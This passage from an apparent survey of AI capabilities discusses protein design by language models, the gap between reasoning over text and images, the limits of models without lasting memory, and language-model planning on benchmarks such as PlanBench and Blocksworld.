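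In a separate test, GPT-6.2 wrote new amino-acid sequences for known structures, and 85% of its designs for one protein and 62% for another bound their targets. These rates are much higher partly because the model began with a shape already known to work. The models also clearly lacked some knowledge. In predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. OpenAI warns that the models may have memorised some of the structures in its computer-based tests, because those structures were public.

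An earlier experiment by Anthropic shows how much a language model can achieve by using other models' knowledge. Claude ran existing protein models to produce 1,320 designs. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of them (27%) bound, with successes against 14 of 15 targets. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) credits the result to Claude's coordination of these models and to a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that explained how to run a design campaign, rather than to any new grasp of protein physics. GPT-6.2's lower rate is better evidence of what a language model itself knows, because GPT-6.2 had to come up with the shapes itself.

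Proteins are also a favourable case for a language model. Biochemists know how proteins bind from instruments rather than from sight or touch, and they have recorded the results as papers, sequences and lists of coordinates, all of which a model can read. The designs are good evidence that a model can learn usable facts about physical objects from such records. They are much weaker evidence that a model can learn how to fold a shirt, which most people learn by handling shirts and hardly anyone has described in comparable detail.

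## Can models reason about what they see as well as about what they read?

Most models reason less well about images than about text, even when both contain the same question. Researchers call this drop the modality gap. If the image only shows printed words, the gap comes largely from how the model has learned to respond to images, and a little extra training can remove most of it. The gap is harder to close when a model has to recognise objects, count them or judge which way they face.

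### How an image reaches a language model

A language network works on vectors, so something else has to turn the image into vectors first. In the common design that Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, examine, a vision encoder divides the image into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each. A smaller network, the connector, converts these into vectors of the length that the language network uses. They then join the vectors for the text tokens in a single sequence. If $E$ is the encoder, $C$ the connector and $T$ the step that turns text into vectors, then

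$$\text{answer} = \text{LM}\big(C(E(\text{image})),\ T(\text{text})\big).$$

Detail can be lost at each stage. Shrinking a large photograph may blur a small label before it reaches the encoder. The encoder then compresses each patch into one vector, and some connectors reduce the number of vectors. For an image of 576 patches, the open model LLaVA passes 576 vectors to the language model, Qwen2.5-VL merges them in groups of four to leave 144, and Idefics2 leaves only 64.

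Li and colleagues studied what connectors do by comparing each image's nearest neighbours, meaning the images with the most similar vectors, before and after the connector. Roughly half the neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and about 90% in Qwen2.5-VL. Such changes can make the vectors more useful or less. When the researchers used the vectors to find photos of the same bird species, LLaVA's connector lowered the success rate from 21.8% to 17.2%, while Qwen2.5-VL's raised it from 11.7% to 26.4%.

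They also trained networks to recover the original patch vectors from the connector's output. Models tended to struggle with questions about the areas that were hardest to recover. For example, LLaVA wrongly gave "18" as the fifth number in a photo, and several patches showing the relevant part of the image were among the hardest to recover. This suggests that the connector may lose details the models need, although better recovery networks might have recovered more.

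### The same words as text and as pixels

A simple way to measure the modality gap is to print a text question as an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, did this with seven models. On GSM8K's school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 30.7%. When the model first transcribed the image and then solved the problem from its transcript, it scored 94.8%, so misreading didn't cause the drop. When it answered directly from the image, its responses were too short to include any working, averaging 32 characters compared with 617 for the text.

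The researchers conclude that images make models skip their reasoning. They sorted 5,245 errors by type and found that miscalculations made up 16.7% of the errors on images and 11.1% of those on text, while the shares due to faulty reasoning or missing knowledge hardly differed. The larger share of miscalculations on images fits their explanation, because written steps help prevent such errors.

The gap varied widely, however. GPT-5.2 scored about 96% on GSM8K in both forms. Changing the font could shift a model's accuracy by up to 38 points. A handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, even though the two models checked could transcribe it almost perfectly. On questions about scientific papers, nearly every model did better with images of the original pages than with plain text. GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with the images and 51.9% with the text. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because models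 have trained on many such pages. The layout may also help, since plain text can lose the structure of a page.

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, measured how much of the loss comes from misreading. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Let $a_t$ be a model's accuracy on the original text, $a_v$ its accuracy on the image, and $a_x$ its accuracy when it transcribes the image and then works from the transcript. The total loss splits into two parts:

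$$a_t - a_v = (a_t - a_x) + (a_x - a_v).$$

The first part, $a_t - a_x$, is the perception-control gap, the loss from working with a transcript that may contain mistakes. The second, $a_x - a_v$, is the reasoning-access gap, the further loss when the model reasons directly from the image. InternVL3.5-1B, a small open model, scored 45.07% on text, 44.73% on its transcripts and 37.27% on images. Its perception-control gap was 0.34 points and its reasoning-access gap was 7.46 points, so misreading explains only about 4% of the total loss of 7.80 points.

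This method may underestimate misreading. A model transcribing an image must go through it word by word, but it may read less carefully when it only has to solve the problem. Lau and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 92% of the problems it answered wrongly. But it transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly, and it got about a quarter of them wrong even when given them as text, so most of those errors probably had nothing to do with the image.

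The two studies seem to disagree about why reasoning suffers. In the earlier study, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote much shorter responses to images than to text. In the later one, its responses averaged 985 tokens for images and 949 for text. The prompts probably explain this difference. Lau and colleagues told models to reason step by step, while Sun and colleagues treat such an instruction as a separate remedy. With the instruction, the model's gap between text and images was under 5 points instead of 63, though the problems were also different. Leaving out reasoning steps can therefore explain the large drops, but not the few points that models still lose when they write out their steps. Newer models also do worse on images. On the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 82.0% to 77.8% when the questions came as images, and Gemma 4 31B fell from 76.1% to 66.0%.

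### Pictures in place of words

Showing a model a page of printed words tests its reading, but most of what people see isn't text. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the words in questions from the academic exam MMLU with pictures of the things they name, such as a gas tank or a set of playing cards. The resulting 1,516 questions contain an average of 4.6 pictures each.

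All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by an average of 19.6 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash lost the least, at 4.2 points, and InternVL2-8B lost 47.4. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. In a closer analysis of nine models, the average gap was 13.5 points for questions with one picture and around 20 for questions with more than one.

Two control experiments help locate the problem. In one, the researchers restored the words and added blank white images. Accuracy stayed within a point of the text score, so the extra length did no harm. In the other, they replaced each picture with an image of the printed word. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.4% with ordinary text, 97.6% with images of printed words and 92.6% with pictures. In seven of the nine models tested, 72% to 95% of the drop in accuracy from text to pictures appeared only with the real pictures. These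 models could read words in an image fairly well but often failed to recognise what a picture stood for, or to use it to answer the question.

Some of the pictures may have been unclear. Two people asked to pick the concept each picture showed from four options were right 92% and 89% of the time. At that rate, if the mistakes were spread evenly, about a third of the questions would contain at least one picture that a person would misidentify. Hua and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could still answer when captions replaced the pictures. But they tested people only on the pictures, not the full questions, so people might show part of the same gap.

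### Abstract puzzles as numbers and as colours

ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the text version, the digits 0 to 9 stand for the colours, so the text contains everything in the image.

Beger, Yi, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave both versions of the puzzles to three reasoning models. They also asked each model to state its rule, and judged whether it was the rule the puzzle's designers had intended. The table shows percentages of all puzzles, with the models set to a medium level of reasoning.

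| Solver | Correct grid, from text | Correct grid, from image | Correct grid, from image with Python | Intended rule, from image with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested | not tested |

On text, o3 slightly outscored people, who saw the puzzles as images. But it didn't always find the rule that people find. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Working from text, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels that someone looking at the grids never sees. When the models could use Python, about 27% of the correct text answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did 19% of Claude's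 and 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. People might also have used such shortcuts if they had seen numbers.

When given images, the models often stated the intended rule but still produced the wrong grid. This is likely because a single wrong cell counts as failure. A model that got each cell of a 10-by-10 grid right 98% of the time would get the whole grid right only 13% of the time. Beger and colleagues are right that accuracy can overstate what a model understands from text and understate what it understands from an image.

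Some of the weakness has little to do with vision. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind and gave them to newer open models as text only. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids overall and 83.3% of those about finding a centre, but only 40.3% of those about order and 33.3% of those about counting. Writing a grid as rows of digits may make objects harder to pick out, because the digits that form a vertical bar, for example, are far apart in the text.

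### Everyday vision in late 2026

The ConceptARC image results are from 2025, and models have improved since then. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions about images, sorted into 21 abilities. They kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly and nobody could answer it without the image. They then removed questions that were too easy for models. A model passes a question if any of its three attempts is right.

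GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6%, just ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max with 63.9%. The table shows how uneven Astra's abilities are and compares them with those of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising grids | 54.3% | 92.6% |
| Recognising shapes | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Perceiving mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Judging relative orientation | 23.1% | 56.5% |
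| Recognising characters | 19.6% | 53.9% |
| Reading text content | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

In one counting question, 106 rings have the same colour as a marked ring, and Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in three attempts. In another image, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto", which Astra read as "Grito" all three times, presumably because *grito* is Spanish for "shout". It also said a fox glancing to the left was looking straight at the viewer.

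These scores don't show how often Astra misreads ordinary images, because the researchers removed the easy questions. But counting the best of three attempts inflates the models' scores. If Astra solved 65.6% of the questions at least once in three tries, its accuracy on a single try could be as low as 30%. Su and colleagues also note that a wrong answer can come from misunderstanding the question or reasoning badly. Still, most of the questions need little reasoning, and perceptual errors were also the main cause of failure on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam.

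### A separate ability or an input problem?

One view is that perception is a separate ability, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and that no amount of skill with text can replace it. Describing an image in words still requires perception, because whoever writes the description has to see the image first.

Hua and colleagues provide some support for this view. Among open models without reasoning training, those trained with ten times as much compute had a gap only 2.8 points smaller. If that trend held, closing a gap of 20 points would take about ten million times as much compute. Asking models to reason step by step didn't reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL-7B extra training on text alone, its gap grew from 23.2 to 26.8 points.

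The opposing view is that models can already reason well enough, and that better encoders and training will let them do it from images. Sun and colleagues argue this for printed text. They had Qwen3-VL-8B solve problems as text, kept its correct solutions, and trained it to give the same solutions when it saw the problems as images. Lau and colleagues selected problems that a model had solved as text but not as images, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to the image versions. The table shows each method's results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

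| Training by | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GSM8K printed as images | 30.7% | 92.7% |
| Lau and colleagues | MATH-500 printed as images | 70.9% | 82.4% |
| Lau and colleagues | Mathematics with diagrams (MathVerse) | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| Lau and colleagues | Questions about charts (ChartQAPro) | 41.4% | 42.3% |
| Lau and colleagues | Spatial relationships in homes (RoboSpatial-Home) | 48.9% | 50.3% |

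Sun and colleagues got this result without changing the vision encoder, so the encoder must already have been passing on the information the model needed. Part of the gain in the other study came from extra practice at mathematics. The same reinforcement learning on plain-text problems raised the score on printed MATH-500 problems to 79.3%, but the score on MathVerse reached only 57.5%. Training on images therefore helped with diagrams, but performance on chart and spatial questions did not improve much.

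For pictures of objects, Hua and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B the same extra training examples with pictures in place of some words. Its gap shrank to 16.7 points but remained large.

Both views are partly right. Skill with text doesn't automatically bring skill at perception, as models' trouble with pictures and counting shows. But models can learn to see better, and the difference between the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests that they are improving quickly, although Sol's score may be too low if similar models helped to screen the questions. If the improvement comes from training on images, it is evidence against the claim that textual reasoning is sufficient for general intelligence, even if models eventually reason about images as well as they do about text.

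A defender of that claim could reply that a model can write software to interpret images. This is roughly what o3 did on ConceptARC, where access to Python raised its accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could use computer-vision libraries. Coloured grids suit this approach because a short program can read every cell exactly. Writing a program to count the objects on a crowded shelf is much harder, mainly because the program has to determine where one object ends and the next begins.

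## What can a model not do without lasting memory?

A language model without lasting memory can't get better at a job by doing it. It can learn a lot from the text in its context, but its weights stay the same, and what it learned is lost when the session ends unless it has been written down. Developers now give models notes, searchable archives and very long context windows, which make up for much of this. Researchers disagree about whether these aids count as memory and whether better versions of them will be enough.

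### Weights, window and notes

A model's weights hold what it learned in training. That knowledge is broad and always available, but it stops when training ended. The context window holds the current conversation word for word until the conversation ends. For anything else, the model has to find a file, a database entry or a web page and copy the relevant part into the window.

Suppose a bookkeeper tells a model on Monday that one supplier's invoices always list the tax twice. The model allows for this for the rest of the session. On Tuesday, a new session starts with the same weights and an empty context window, so the correction is lost. A note will help only if someone wrote one and the software fetches it when that supplier's next invoice arrives. A human assistant would remember the correction, and after a few months would also have a sense of which suppliers to double-check, without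 having written it down.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, treats learning from experience as a rule $U$ that turns a system's current state and a new experience into a changed state. In simplified symbols,

$$(W_{\text{new}},\ N_{\text{new}}) = U(W,\ N,\ E).$$

Here $W$ is the model's weights, $N$ is what the harness (the software around the model) stores outside the weights, such as notes and saved procedures, and $E$ is the new experience. In most deployed systems $W$ never changes, so the system must store everything it learns in $N$. By this definition, taking notes is a form of continual learning if it improves later work without damaging earlier abilities.

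### Why GPT-4 and GPT-5 got no marks

The storage tests of Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter because they rule out notes and other external tools. In one example, the model learns an invented cipher and must use it in a later session. In another, a user asks for the Oxford comma, and the model must still use it a week later without a reminder. A model with fixed weights has nowhere to keep the cipher between sessions, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 were almost certain to score zero.

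Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. Long context windows stand in for memory, but they are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to tasks that take weeks. Web search masks both a model's trouble retrieving what its weights contain and its lack of a private, updatable record of its own experience. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that people will mistake these workarounds for real breadth of ability. They suggest that a proper memory might be a small module whose weights keep adjusting as the system gains experience.

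One can reply that a model doesn't need lasting memory if it has a substitute that works. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience, and they allow a system to adapt by any means, including through its context. A doctor who relies on good patient records isn't a worse doctor for it. If an assistant with notes does everything that an assistant with lasting memory would do, it is hard to say what it lacks. Testing a system without its notes helps find where it is weak, but doesn't measure well what the whole system can do, which depends on what the notes leave out.

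### Twenty days of notes

Imagine a building project that adds 50,000 tokens of notes a day, including meeting transcripts, test results and emails. A one-million-token window is full after

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000} = 20 \text{ days}.$$

Six months of notes would come to about 9 million tokens.

For those 20 days, a leading model can find things in the notes very well. In OpenAI's MRCR test, described earlier, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the longest conversations, of up to a million tokens. It scored 100% on those of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, up from 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts. If the project's notes were like the test, Astra would make almost no errors until about day 10 and few until day 20. After that, some of the notes have to be left out.

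Summarising keeps the decisions and drops most of the detail. If software condenses each day to 2,500 tokens, the window lasts 400 days. But suppose the team rejected a cheap pump on day 3 because it vibrated at low speed, and the summary records only which pump they bought. The model may then recommend the cheap one on day 60. OpenAI acknowledges that its summaries could omit why a fix had failed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes Anthropic's coding agent undoing a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Summarising the summaries loses more detail. If each round keeps 95% of the details, only about 5% are left after 60 rounds.

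It is also hard to know in advance which details will matter. Yu and Hu (2026), in *VitaBench*, compared the effects of keeping a memory exact, compressing it, merging it with others or deleting it. The best choice over a short period differed from the best choice over the full period in 60.2% of cases in one set of tests and 56.5% in the other. A system that keeps whatever is useful in the short term would therefore often keep the wrong things.

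Retrieval keeps the original notes in an archive and fetches a few passages when the model needs them. The remark about vibration survives word for word, but the model has to think to look for it, and a search for pump prices might miss it. Retrieval also does badly with patterns that no single note states, such as an inspector who is always stricter after rain. The archive will also contain both last month's budget and the current one. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) therefore tests whether an agent acts on the latest value, and *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether answers avoid memories that have become invalid.

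Many systems combine these methods. In OpenAI's Codex, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. Astra also did much better on the games described in a later section when the harness preserved its reasoning between requests.

The third option is to train the model on the notes. This takes up no space in the window and needs no search, and it might give the model something like the human assistant's sense of which suppliers to check. But the model may lose exact details, such as a phone number, and the source of each fact. One wrong entry is much harder to correct in the weights than in a file. Training can also damage the model's existing knowledge.

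### Memory across sessions

*Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and harness on 120 simulated jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one job, an engineer looks after an old processor design. The first assignment includes finding which later bug fixes affect the design, and the third depends on having noticed that one of those fixes needs a signal the design lacks. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the harness could carry notes and procedures between assignments and between jobs. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, did best. With one chance to revise after feedback, it passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 28 of the 120 jobs.

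These scores depend on much more than memory. An assignment has 27 checklist items on average, and missing any one of them fails the assignment. An agent that got each item right 97% of the time, independently, would pass 44% of assignments of that length. A failed assignment also ends the job, and all later assignments in that job count as failures.

Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments and, of the later ones it reached, 66% of the second, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. Its pass rate dropped after the first assignment but did not show the steady decline one might expect if poor memory were the main obstacle. However, the jobs that lasted longest were probably the easier ones, which may have hidden a decline. The benchmark's makers note that measuring the value of what an agent carries between jobs would take a matched run that resets the harness before each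 job. The choice of harness clearly matters, since the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in one harness and 16.8% in another.

Storing memories in a model's parameters can work better than giving it more context. *RPMem* (2026) trained a memory that stores information from past sessions as parameters instead of text. On a benchmark of remembering users across sessions, five models scored higher with this memory than with the full history or no history. The gain over the better of those two ranged from 6 to 20 percentage points.

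### Learning without forgetting

Training a network on new material tends to damage its existing knowledge, because the same weights serve many purposes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a small, 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights.

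With their own method, the score fell by only 11%. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. For each batch of new text, the method gives slot $i$ the score

$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j} \times \log\frac{1{,}001}{n_i + 1},$$

where $c_i$ is how often the new text uses the slot, and $n_i$ is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text use it. If all 1,000 use a slot, the logarithm is zero, so the slot scores zero however much the new text relies on it. If only nine use it, the logarithm is 4.6. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores, which are the ones that matter for the new fact and for little else.

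However, the gains can be small. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) added such a memory to an existing model and trained it on medical exam questions. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 34.4% to 36.9%, while its accuracy on trivia fell by 0.4 points. Replacing part of the existing model instead lowered trivia accuracy by 5 to 8 points and raised medical accuracy by only about one point.

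Another method moves lessons from the context window into the weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a model. The first is given a question and an expert's answer, and the second only the question. The second copy writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the first copy's. Because the model trains on answers it wrote itself, its weights should change less than if it imitated the expert directly. One model trained this way learned to answer chemistry questions, use software tools and reason about medicine in turn, and kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary training, each skill declined once training on the next began.

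Shenfeld and colleagues report that their method also teaches models new tasks better than ordinary training does. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), a larger comparison, found that this doesn't hold in general. Across more than 1,200 training runs on two models and five tasks, models learned the most from ordinary training on most tasks. Most versions of self-distillation did cause less forgetting for the amount learned. In both this work and that of Lin and colleagues, researchers also chose what the model should learn, whereas an employee has to work out which of the day's events are worth remembering.

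### The main missing piece?

Patel calls the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. Patel spent more than a hundred hours trying to use models to tidy podcast transcripts and pick clips, rated them five out of ten, and still hired people, because people improve. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each pupil one attempt and then handing written advice to the next. No set of instructions, however refined, would teach a pupil to play. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

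The saxophone example slightly overstates the case, because playing the instrument depends on the lips and fingers. A rule such as "cut any story that runs over two minutes" can be written down in full. But an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy may be more like saxophone playing, which is hard to convey in writing. Patel found that models picked up some of this sense during a session, then lost it when the session ended.

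Silver and Sutton argue more broadly that people and animals live in one continuous stream of experience, while a language model mostly has short episodes with little connecting them. A health assistant that followed someone's sleep and exercise for months could learn which advice worked for that person. They also think a system gets past the errors in what people have written by learning from experience. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and reasoning in those terms would not have corrected it without observation. They cite AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated another hundred million by trial and error. This is good evidence for learning from experience, but AlphaProof did that learning in training, so it doesn't show that a system must keep learning once people are using it.

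Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in a February 2026 interview that broad training and learning within the context window may be enough, or nearly enough. Amodei compared learning within the context window to human learning on the job, but said it was a little weaker and more short-term. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and a model that reads a company's code into its window can skip months of getting to know it. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code already records most of what a newcomer needs, and added that models get worse as their contexts grow. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem that requires training models at those lengths and finding enough chip memory to run them. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning itself within a year or two.

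Astra's results seven months later support Amodei on contexts of up to a million tokens, at least for finding information. They don't show whether a model could make good use of the 9 million tokens that the building project would produce in six months. Longer contexts will probably be enough for work that leaves a full written record, but much less so for work that people learn mainly by practice, because they can't supply what nobody wrote down. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's essay, argues that even models that never gained lasting memory could transform the economy, because people would build their work around what the models can do. That may be true, but models could be that useful without being generally intelligent.

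The dispute also affects whether textual reasoning could be sufficient for general intelligence. A model uses textual reasoning to decide what to write down, find it later and see how it applies. If notes and long context windows are enough, a model that reasons well enough could therefore largely provide its own memory. If lasting skill requires changes to the weights, the model would also need a separate learning mechanism.

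## Can language models plan?

Language models can now plan about as well as specialised software when a text lists every possible action and any working plan is acceptable. Early models failed at tiny problems of this kind, which led some researchers to conclude that language models can't plan at all. Models are still less dependable when they have to find the shortest plan or carry out a long plan without mistakes.

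### What a planning problem is

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If $s$ is the current state, an action $a$ is allowed when $s$ contains all its preconditions, and it leads to the state

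$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a),$$

where $\text{del}(a)$ is the set of facts that the action makes false and $\text{add}(a)$ the set it makes true. A plan is a sequence of allowed actions that ends in a state containing every fact in the goal.

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. To stack the red block on the blue block, the hand must be holding the red block, and the blue block must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Afterwards, the red block is on the blue block, the hand is empty, and the blue block is no longer clear.

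Suppose the yellow block is on the red one, and the red and blue blocks are on the table. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on yellow. This plan works:

1. Unstack yellow from red.
2. Put yellow on the table.
3. Pick up blue.
4. Stack blue on yellow.
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on blue.

The order matters because someone who started with "red on blue" could achieve it in four actions, but would then have to take red off again to put blue on yellow. Much of the difficulty of planning comes from steps that undo one another like this.

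### Early failures and changed names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 Blocksworld problems, most with only a few blocks. InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. GPT-4 did no better when it was given a sequence of actions and only had to work out the resulting state; it was right 31.8% of the time. So part of its difficulty was keeping track of the blocks rather than choosing actions.

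PlanBench also includes obfuscated problems, which keep the rules but change the names. In the version printed in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), picking up a block becomes "attack", holding it becomes "pain", and having an empty hand becomes "harmony". Planning software does equally well on the original and obfuscated problems because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. A language model should also be able to solve the obfuscated problems if it reasons from the stated rules, but not if it recalls text about stacking blocks.

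Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that the best ordinary model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the original problems, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the obfuscated ones. This drop doesn't by itself show that a model was recalling plans, because misleading names would probably slow people down too. But even when the researchers told GPT-4 what each odd word stood for, it solved only 10% of the obfuscated problems, compared with about a third of the originals. A model that reasoned from the rules should have been able to translate the problems and do about as well on both.

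### Proposing plans and checking them

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who helped create PlanBench, concluded from such results that language models can neither make nor check plans on their own. One reason given in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) is that a model takes the same time to produce the next token however hard the question is, so it can't be working out the answer. Another is that people confuse knowledge about plans with plans that work. For example, a model may list everything a wedding needs but schedule the caterers to arrive before the hall is unlocked.

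They also deny that a model can fix its plans by criticising them. When GPT-4 tried to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched, it was no better at checking answers than at producing them. Letting it check its own work made the results worse, because it rejected some correct colourings and ended with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues therefore pair the model with a reliable external checker. For a formally described problem, the loop works like this:

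1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. The checker starts from the initial state and goes through the plan, testing each action's preconditions and then applying its effects.
3. If every action was allowed and the final state contains the goal, the loop returns the plan and stops.
4. Otherwise the checker reports a fault, such as "step 3 picks up blue, but the hand is already holding yellow".
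5. The software adds this report to the prompt, the model proposes another plan, and the loop goes back to step 2 until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Any plan the loop produces is correct if the problem description is correct, but the loop may end without producing one. Within 15 rounds, the loop raised success to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, a set of problems about moving packages by truck and plane. It reached only about 10% on obfuscated Blocksworld, because the model rarely proposed anything plausible enough to build on.

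The argument about computing time applies only weakly to reasoning models, because they can write a longer chain of thought for a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that asking a model to write out its steps changes the question, but reasoning models write them without being asked.

### The first reasoning models

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on Blocksworld problems. The model solved 97.8% of the original problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names, and 37.3% of those with random strings as names, on which earlier models had scored zero. The random-string problems also used a formal notation instead of English, so the names may not explain all of the drop from 52.8% to 37.3%.

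The model was still fragile. It solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 actions. Given 100 small problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote full plans for 54. It was also slow and expensive, taking about 40 seconds per problem on the original set and costing about $42 per 100 problems. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved every problem in a fraction of a second on a personal computer.

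Adding a checker raised o1-preview's success rate on the larger Blocksworld problems from 24% to 98% within seven rounds. Repeated guessing alone is unlikely to explain this, since at least one of seven independent attempts with a 24% chance each would succeed about 85% of the time, and less often if some problems were harder than others. The model probably made good use of the checker's reports. The gains were smaller on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes (13% to 44%), and on planning trips through ten cities (4% to 16%).

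### Catching up with planning software

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with three leading planning programs. Its latest version includes models from 2026. The test used 360 new problems generated from eight domains, which are families of problems that share the same actions. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and separate software checked the plans. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem.

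| System | Type | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planning program | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | Planning program | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Planning program | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

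Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is best treated as a tie, because it depends on which domains the test included. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without that domain, Scorpion Maidu would have led by 211 to 201. Scorpion Maidu also solved 31 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while Gemini solved 16.

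The names were random, so Gemini probably didn't succeed by recalling familiar wording. But its chains of thought show that it often recognised a domain from its structure alone, for instance identifying Sokoban from the way boxes moved on a grid. It did this in four domains and never in the other four. If its success depended mainly on recognition, the random names should have lowered its score more in the domains it didn't recognise. It solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

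The test accepted any valid plan, however wasteful. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) points out that counting solved problems can hide how good the plans are. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This always works, but it moves blocks that were already in the right place.

### Shortest plans with a proof

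In 2026 several of the same researchers used a model to help find plans that are guaranteed to be as short as possible. Their system relies on A\*, a standard search method that explores the states with the lowest value of

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s),$$

where $g(s)$ is the number of actions taken so far and $h(s)$ estimates how many remain. If $h$ never overestimates, the first plan that A\* returns is a shortest one. A better estimate lets the search ignore more states, but someone has to prove that it is never too high.

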